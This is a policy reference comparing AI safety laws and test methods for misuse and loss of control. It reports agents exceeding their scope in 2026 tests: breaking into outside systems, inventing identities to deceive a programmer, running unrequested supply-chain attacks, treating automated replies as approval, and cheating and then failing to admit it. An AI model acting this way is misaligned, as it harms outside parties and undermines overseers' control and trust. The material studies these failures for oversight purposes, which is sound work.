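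According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU Code requires developers always to assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses for these risks, and its CBRN category includes accidents as well as attacks. It also lists model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties) and collusion with other AI models. Although the Code dates from 2025, these tendencies fairly describe what the agents did in July 2026. Of the four instruments, only the Code treats a model's tendencies as a source of risk in such detail.

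NIST AI 800-1 uses the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the example about evading human control, but covers only deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. So a model could fall under the guidance because it can deceive its overseers, but the guidance would address only people who might exploit that ability.

The limit also affects the method, in which a developer is supposed to draw up "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. Every later test and safeguard builds on these profiles, but the first part can't be filled in when no attacker is involved. The draft's treatment of insiders has the same gap, because its example is a person who behaves maliciously or works with an outside attacker.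 By contrast, the EU Code's section on insider threats explicitly includes models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage.

Much of the draft would still help with loss of control. It recommends testing models both during and after training, giving testers enough resources to bring out a model's full ability, and not relying on a safeguard until there is evidence that it works. A developer could apply these steps to agents that exceed their instructions, but the draft doesn't recommend doing so.

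Comments on the two drafts focused on other matters. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked for a way to report misuse after release, a clearer distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks, and coverage of multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The last request comes closest to what happened in July, although it still assumes that someone started the misuse deliberately. SIIA, a software trade association, thought the first draft went beyond what anyone could measure and wanted some practices labelled "aspirational". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil-liberties group, welcomed the second draft's clearer statement of its limits, noting that the guidance doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

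Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then President Trump had rescinded the order from which the draft took its definition of these models. In October 2026, the NSA and two other agencies published voluntary practices that address some of what the draft left out, since the practices define an incident by what an agent does without instructions.

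### Training, internal use and release

Product law usually applies once a product reaches the market, so for AI it misses the period before release, when a model may be more dangerous than it ever is as a product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request. Developers may also give an internal model powers that no customer's agent would get, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs.

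Internal use is also much harder for a regulator to see. Customers, journalists, researchers and competitors notice when a released model misbehaves, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Kwon and Casper call the result circular because a regulator needs information to show that a company or model is covered, but can't demand that information until it has shown this.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, covers a broad list of harms, but its main sanction applies only at deployment, which can weaken its protection against them. The bill directs evaluators to look for loss of control and scheming (a model secretly working against its overseers), and requires developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. That sanction is a ban on deploying models that don't comply, and the bill defines deployment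 as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the rules for years with a powerful internal model and be found out only through a whistleblower or an eventual release.

SB 53 similarly defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but it adds separate duties for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses one "extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records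 law.

The law never defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of agents, the hours they run or how much the company depends on them, and for now the company has to decide. The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily in February. Each change looks minor, so none triggers a disclosure, but by March the model may have very different abilities. The regulator then receives a summary without the test data needed to check it.

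New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses nearly the same language and has the same gaps. But it requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. The state therefore knows which companies to watch, though not which models they run internally. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

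On paper, the EU Code covers the widest range of stages. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance by time, computing power or the tools the model receives, and complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market. They also promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. This promise could in principle stop a training run, although the developer sets the standard and judges whether it is met.

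It is less clear whether European law applies to purely internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and calls it an open question. Kwon and Casper think most such use is covered. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Its duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to tools and company computers would normally meet that condition. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

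Order 14409 applies mostly in the period just before release, although a developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development. The developer can offer officials up to 30 days of access before it gives the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order also rules out any reading that would require a licence or approval before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for designing the arrangement.

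### A worked example: the model that nobody outside ever uses

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It connects the model to its code and computers, and hundreds of copies run experiments that will shape future models. Staff use a version without trained refusals. The company never intends to sell, publish or lend the model.

**Order 14409** applies only if the company volunteers by asking the NSA whether the model meets the hacking threshold. If the NSA says it does, the model becomes a covered frontier model. That changes very little, because the 30 days of government access come before a release to partners, and the company will not release this model to partners.

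**SB 53** applies because the model exceeds the computing threshold and the company exceeds the revenue threshold. The company's published framework must cover internal use, including evasion of oversight, and the security of the unreleased weights. The company must also send summaries of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not have to publish a report on this model until deployment.

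**The EU Code probably covers the model if the company has signed it and uses the model in the EU.** The model was trained with well over 10²⁵ operations, and under Kwon and Casper's reading, using it internally would count as placing it on the market. Coverage is more doubtful if all the staff and computers are in California, because Kwon and Casper's argument concerns systems deployed inside the EU. Even if the model is covered, they expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on a model's abilities and risks is tied to its release.

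**NIST AI 800-1 covers only misuse.** The guidance would have the company consider whether someone might steal the model or an employee might abuse it, but not what the hundreds of copies of the model might do on their own.

If the company in the example had revenue of $300 million, it would no longer have to publish a framework or send summaries under SB 53. If the model had instead been trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not cover it, but the EU presumption would still apply. Order 14409 does not depend on revenue or computing power, so these changes would affect how it applies only if less training made the model worse at hacking.

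The copies in the example do useful work, but OpenAI's July agents were taking a test, and the prototype's first warning signs appeared during training. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, where a model is working and producing value, from development. A developer could therefore argue that a model under test isn't yet in "extensive" internal use, though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions development, which supports the opposite argument. Legislators would be safest naming training and testing explicitly, since the best-documented case began there.

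### The renamed institutes

The public bodies that test models have moved towards security as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department changed the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which had written NIST AI 800-1, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The new names are only a rough guide to what each body tests. In 2025 the American centre concentrated on cyberattack and CBRN risks. The British institute also tests for dangerous hacking skills, but its July 2026 hacking challenge produced some of the best public evidence on mild loss of control, because investigators counted the agents' unsanctioned actions. A security test can therefore reveal a control problem if the people running it record actions the agents took without being asked.

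Neither body can force a developer to act on its findings. The experts who led the work on the EU safety chapter admired the British institute's success in hiring but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce. In the United States, Order 14409 has the NSA decide which models are covered. NIST, the American centre's parent body, takes part only through consultation with the Commerce Secretary. This suits a classified hacking benchmark, but it gives the lead to an agency whose task under the order is to measure one ability.

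### Should security rules stay narrow?

Supporters of a narrow scope can argue first that hacking ability is easier to measure than loss of control. A hacking test has a fairly clear result, because the agent either gets into the system or doesn't. There is no equally clear test for whether people will be able to stop a future model, and the evidence for the most severe degrees of loss of control remains weak. A regulator with a vague mandate may spend its effort arguing over definitions or require paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

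The contrast is weaker than it looks, though. NIST AI 800-1 devotes a section to the difficulty of measuring misuse. Testers struggle to imitate real attackers, success on one task may be weak evidence of success on another, and harm usually depends on many steps outside the model. Some aspects of loss of control, by contrast, are easy to count, and the British institute and OpenAI both counted unauthorised actions in their tests. Neither these counts nor hacking scores predict a catastrophe.

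Political support is a stronger argument for the narrow scope. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May 2026 over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's account. The final version also cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. An order that also covered loss of control might never have been signed. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, also suggests that the voluntary arrangement could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

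Even so, California and the EU both included loss of control, so the political obstacle is partly specific to Washington in 2026. Starting with a narrow rule is also risky because officials build their tests, staff and legal powers around the harms it names, and they may have little to work with when a different harm occurs.

The argument from burden is the least convincing, because there are other ways to reduce the burden. California exempts smaller companies from most duties but keeps loss of control on its list of risks for the largest. Those companies already test their models for hacking ability, and recording unauthorised actions during the same tests should cost far less than running a separate programme. The burden is greater if a rule requires a company to reassess an internal model after every modification, since such models may change daily.

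Order 14409 might achieve more by applying at an earlier stage than by covering more harms. If developers had to submit a model to the hacking benchmark before using it widely inside the company, the government would learn about systems like OpenAI's prototype before they left the company. This would also help against misuse, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. However, the order now rules out mandatory checks, so that would have to change, and the government would still need a second test of what the model does when nobody tells it to hack.

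## Testing what a model can do and what it chooses to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push for its best performance. A behaviour test measures what the model does when left to choose, including whether it exceeds its instructions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats these as separate questions and argues that policymakers need to engage with both.

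Capability tests serve both problems, because a break-in takes the same skill whether a person or the model starts it. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking, partly because the model had found and combined flaws in a hardened operating system. OpenAI then said it had to guard against two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation.

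When a model fails a capability test, that is reassuring about both misuse and loss of control, because the model cannot use a skill it lacks. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for making this "inability" argument about hacking. But the argument no longer applies once a model passes the test. To judge the risk of misuse, a regulator then needs to know who can get access to the model and how much it would help them. To judge the risk of loss of control, the regulator needs to know how often the model uses the ability when nobody has asked it to, which a capability score doesn't measure.

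### A simulated network attack, step by step

One of AISI's capability tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describe how it works:

1. AISI builds a network of virtual computers and plants a route through it that ends at a protected database.
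2. It divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that human experts would need 20 hours for the whole route.
3. It gives an agent the goal of stealing the data, a set of standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.
4. It has the developer's filters against hacking switched off, as is standard in its hacking tests, so that they don't hide what the model can do.
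5. It runs the agent several times and records how many steps each attempt completes.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. Counting steps gives some warning before a model can finish the whole attack, which a pass-or-fail result would not.

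AISI later received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to solve. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, even when the model's name stays the same. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI found that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

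The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm did not count against the agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes from separate tests that hacking evaluations need active defenders, because models may soon solve all those without them.

AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with an American security company and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted route, so an agent must discover one. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

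The prediction was wrong. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Given only the objective, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

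Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about this result. The developer's safeguards were off, no security staff were responding, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still without login credentials. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

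Results on real systems support his caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

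Some of Zero Energy's limits matter more for misuse than for loss of control. An outside attacker would normally have to break into the network first, whereas a developer's own agent usually starts inside it, as the model did here. The missing safeguards also match the conditions of a developer's own agent more closely, since OpenAI's agents were running without customer filters when they broke into Hugging Face. The result is therefore probably better evidence of what an unsupervised agent could do inside a company than of what a criminal with a customer account could do.

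### What an uplift study compares

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. That would require an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one.

The best example is a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

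The comparison group shows what novices achieve with the tools they would have anyway. Measured against that group, the estimated uplift from AI on the core sequence is slightly negative, at minus 1.4 percentage points, so the 5.2% should not be read as the share of novices whom AI enabled to do the work. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined, which would inflate the estimated uplift if participants picked their own group.

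The trial doesn't establish that the models were useless, because so few people finished. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, and the groups were almost equal in size. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the difference, from about 9 percentage points fewer completions with AI to about 6 points more. At the top of that range, AI would have nearly doubled the novices' success. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

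The trial used models from mid-2025, so its finding can't be carried over to those of late 2026, but its lesson about testing methods is more lasting. Models had been doing well on written biology tests, yet the people using them were hardly more likely to complete the practical work. A capability test that leaves out human users can therefore overstate the risk of misuse by novices. This bias doesn't arise with an agent that works alone on a computer, because the model carries out the task itself.

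Loss of control has no attacker to put in a comparison group, so testers count every harmful action in full. They can still compare a new model with an older one, the same model under different instructions, or an agent with a human employee who has the same access. The last comparison would help a company decide whether to replace staff with agents. But a model that misbehaves less than its predecessor may still misbehave too often, particularly if the company runs ten times as many copies of it.

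### The 122 runs of July 2026

Behaviour tests report how often a model does something that nobody authorised. AISI's 122 runs of July 2026 produced such a figure by accident. AISI had planned them as a capability test, to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, and it looked for unsanctioned actions only after its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to separate the models:

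| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The overall rate of 10 in 122, or about 8%, therefore describes none of these models well. The 19 actions were also not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. If AISI had completely isolated the agents from each other, the count might have been lower.

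Several features of the test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. This was similar to the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test that month, though AISI notes that agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need such instructions.

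The missing instruction gives the agents some excuse in borderline cases, such as looking up a solution online. It is a much weaker excuse for inventing identities to deceive a volunteer programmer, which a human contractor would know to avoid without a written rule. A behaviour test loses much of its value if its instructions forbid every possible misstep, because real users won't write such instructions.

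The agents did not try to escape the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The trouble started with internet access that AISI had given them to download tools. AISI now requires a justification each time it gives agents this access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also ran Zero Energy with the internet off, though a test without internet access is a less realistic measure of what an attacker could do.

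Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. A separate AISI study counted it as cheating when a model pursued its goal by doing something that was outside the task's scope or that the instructions expressly forbade. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so regulators cannot rely on models to report it.

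Cheating also distorts capability scores. If an agent gets the answer by a forbidden route, an automatic scorer may record a skill that the agent never used. Testers who care only about misuse therefore still need to read what agents did, and this also gives them evidence about loss of control.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

In September AISI published a test of behaviour that it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The test was simulated, so no real system was at risk, and the filters against hacking were off. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that others will install. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to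 Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The older models may have had low rates because they were less inclined to attack, or because they tried and lacked the skill to finish. A count of completed attacks doesn't separate these causes, so a rise from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't by itself mean that the newer model respects limits less. AISI also reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

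AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer would want an agent to ask first, but asking protects nobody unless a person reads the request and can refuse it. A company that lets software approve its agents' requests could end up with a record of permissions that no person gave.

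OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

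These results can all be correct, because each test puts the model in a different situation. A model may learn to respect limits in the situations its developer thought to train and test, but ignore them elsewhere. OpenAI seems to accept this. On 9 September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it amended the card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had constructed after training, which matters because a model's success in situations it has practised is weak evidence about new ones.

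The disagreement matters for any rule that relies on behaviour tests, because developers who may choose the test can be expected to publish the one on which the new model looks best. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since it will often be the test they worked hardest to pass. A second test by a body that took no part in the training is worth more than additional runs of the first. AISI adds that even its own approach depends heavily on information from past incidents, and that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

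### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and see no harmful unauthorised action. The true rate could be zero, or low enough that none happened to occur in 300 runs. If the chance of a harmful action is *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 runs without a harmful action therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates.

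A harmful-action rate of 1%, which is small in a test, would mean 10,000 harmful actions over a million runs in use. If a test finds no harmful actions, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate.

| Clean test runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Events that rate would produce in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
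| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last row corresponds to the rate of 1 in 100,000 from the invented example earlier in this reference. Reaching it with a test as long as Zero Energy would take 300,000 runs at $168 each, or about $50 million for one version of one model, and the next version would need its own test. Shorter tests are cheaper, but they give agents less time to get into trouble, and the July incidents developed over days.

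The same arithmetic applies to the five models that did nothing wrong in AISI's July runs. They had 44 runs between them, or about 9 each. A model with nine clean runs could still have a misbehavior rate as high as about 28%, which is above the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, so their clean records are not evidence that they were better behaved.

Rare events also make misuse testing difficult, but testers can often avoid the problem because one convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that a model will not do something requires ruling out every occasion on which it might, and each additional customer adds more occasions.

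The bound also assumes that runs are independent and that the model behaves in use as it does under test, and agents can violate both assumptions. Runs are no longer independent when agents leave each other messages, as happened at both AISI and OpenAI, and a thousand agents sharing one badly designed network may behave more like a single trial than a thousand. AISI calls the model's possible awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September result, and the same limitation applies to any test that a model can recognise as a test.

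Even a model that doesn't recognise when it is being tested may act differently in use because its circumstances have changed. In OpenAI's tests after the July intrusion, its commercial set-up greatly reduced attacks on outside infrastructure. Other changes could raise the rate, such as a customer giving the agent more access, a harder task or less supervision. The 1% bound applies to the tested combination of model, tools and instructions, so a regulator should ask for a new test when any of these changes substantially.

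Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by counting preparatory steps as well as completed attacks, much as AISI counts the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If an agent creates a false identity in 20 of 300 runs but never completes an attack, counting only completed attacks would miss those 20 runs. Testers can also build situations where the model is more likely to break the rules, such as an impossible task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. This makes failures easier to find and study, but the measured failure rate no longer describes ordinary use.

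Only actual use provides a large enough sample to detect the rarest failures. A developer whose agents complete a million runs a month can detect a failure rate far below any it could practically test for before release, provided that it monitors the runs and can stop a harmful one in time. Testing before release can exclude models that misbehave often, but the remaining models still need supervision.

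### How OpenAI turns results into risk tiers

Test results affect a developer's decisions only once somebody has fixed what counts as too high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document for complying with SB 53 and the EU Code, does this with three tiers for each of three risks. (It covers harmful manipulation too, but has set no tiers for it.) In condensed form, the tiers are:

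| Tier | Hacking | Weapons (CBRN) | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection |
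| 3 | Develops working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of control |

OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can run cheaply on every model in scope. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have entered a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score is not conclusive. OpenAI then considers evidence that costs more to gather, including attempts by human experts to bring out dangerous behaviour and tests by outside organisations, and reaches what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats a single round of capability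 testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In some cases it has classed a model as above a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model.

The hacking tiers match available tests fairly well. Zero Energy, for example, gives an agent only a goal and a hardened network, which is close to one of the two descriptions of Tier 3. A regulator could disagree with OpenAI about whether a small simulated network is hard enough, but both would understand the point in dispute.

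In Tier 2 for weapons, OpenAI measures the help a novice receives against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI models. Hong and colleagues compared their AI group with people using the internet of 2025. If developers compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every model could appear to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker grew. A fixed date avoids this problem, but nobody can easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial, so testers must estimate part of the comparison.

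The loss-of-control tiers are much less settled. OpenAI calls them "exploratory" and says they may change substantially, except those for AI self-improvement. The tiers also mostly describe what a model can do. Tier 2 requires an ability to evade detection, but no tier specifies how often a model may exceed its instructions. Two equally capable models could therefore be in the same tier even if one carried out unrequested attacks in 29% of runs and the other in none.

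OpenAI could defend this choice. Rates of misbehaviour change with the setting, as the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra show, while ability is more stable. A model that cannot evade monitoring is also less dangerous when it misbehaves, because somebody can catch it. A tier that marks when monitoring stops working would be very useful to anyone who relies on it.

This defence assumes that the monitoring is on and that people act on what it finds. Neither was true at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. A model in the lowest loss-of-control tier could have caused the same kind of incident if it was good enough at hacking. A better scheme would add a measure of behaviour to each tier, such as the rate of unauthorised actions in tests conducted by outsiders. Either high ability or a high rate of such actions would then trigger stronger safeguards.

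The framework's scope leaves another gap. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI says it may assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but its standard set of tests comes before deployment, and it had no plans to deploy its July prototype.

### How far public benchmarks cover loss of control

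Most developers and regulators cannot build a Zero Energy of their own, so they depend on public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well popular benchmarks fit European law, using an AI model to sort about 195,000 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code tells developers to consider. Most of the relevant questions concerned everyday faults, above all a tendency to invent facts. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, three abilities central to loss of control.

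The study looked only at the most widely used question sets in 2025, and other relevant tests existed. AISI had already published RepliBench, which measures whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. In March 2026 it added SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Both test abilities, so they narrow the gap for capability more than for behaviour. The question sets in the study also covered hacking poorly, which suggests that popular benchmarks neglected security in general and not only loss of control.

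Huang and colleagues later attempted fuller coverage with a loss-of-control score. They divided the problem into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, hacking ability and deception, and measured them with 29 tasks. They took most of the tasks from established benchmarks and wrote new ones for behaviours that those didn't cover. By 2026, then, researchers could assemble a broad set of tests, though mostly from tasks made for other purposes.

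Such a set predicts trouble better for a model overall than for a model in a particular scenario. The score's correlation with failures in simulations was 0.84 across whole models but 0.57 across individual models in individual scenarios, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The score may therefore help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but it would probably give a company much less guidance on whether a particular agent is safe for a particular job. The simulated monitor reviewed each run only after it had finished, so the results don't show whether anyone could have stopped a harmful action in time.

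## Safeguards against users and safeguards against the model

When tests show that a model could cause serious harm, its developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. Safeguards against misuse and loss of control differ more than the tests for them do, because each safeguard has to restrain a specific target. An account ban restrains a customer, while a limit on permissions restrains the model.

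OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks, lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. It covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far beyond anything reported from the Hugging Face intrusion.

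### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place before going further if its model can do a certain thing. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

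The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff test the model and report what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing.
3. If it has crossed one, staff list the ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards for each and measure how well they work.
4. The group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation.
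5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot block a release, because the company's leadership may decide without it.

The "then" half of the rule is also much vaguer than the "if" half. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a developer should pair each measurable level of risk with a measurable level of control. To invent an example, a developer might promise that once a model completes a simulated network attack in half its attempts, the monitors watching it will catch 99% of planted unauthorised actions. OpenAI describes the dangerous abilities in some detail, but asks only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach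 Stein-Perlman welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but complains that it sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment.

OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This makes some sense for misuse, because attackers refused by one model will turn to the other, but little for loss of control. If OpenAI's agents break into a company, the damage is just as great even if a competitor's agents might have done the same.

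These thresholds all concern particular dangers. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested industry-wide limits on general capability instead. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before a model passed each limit. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The test for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. For loss of control, the advantage of a general limit is that nobody needs to foresee which skill will be dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements matter a great deal for agents.

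### The two lists side by side

The table sets out the main safeguards on each list. The rows do not pair them.

| Against malicious users | Also reduces loss of control? | Against a misaligned model | Also reduces misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Partly | Alignment training | Depends on whose wishes the model follows |
| Filters on requests and answers | Partly, if they are on | Narrow permissions | Partly |
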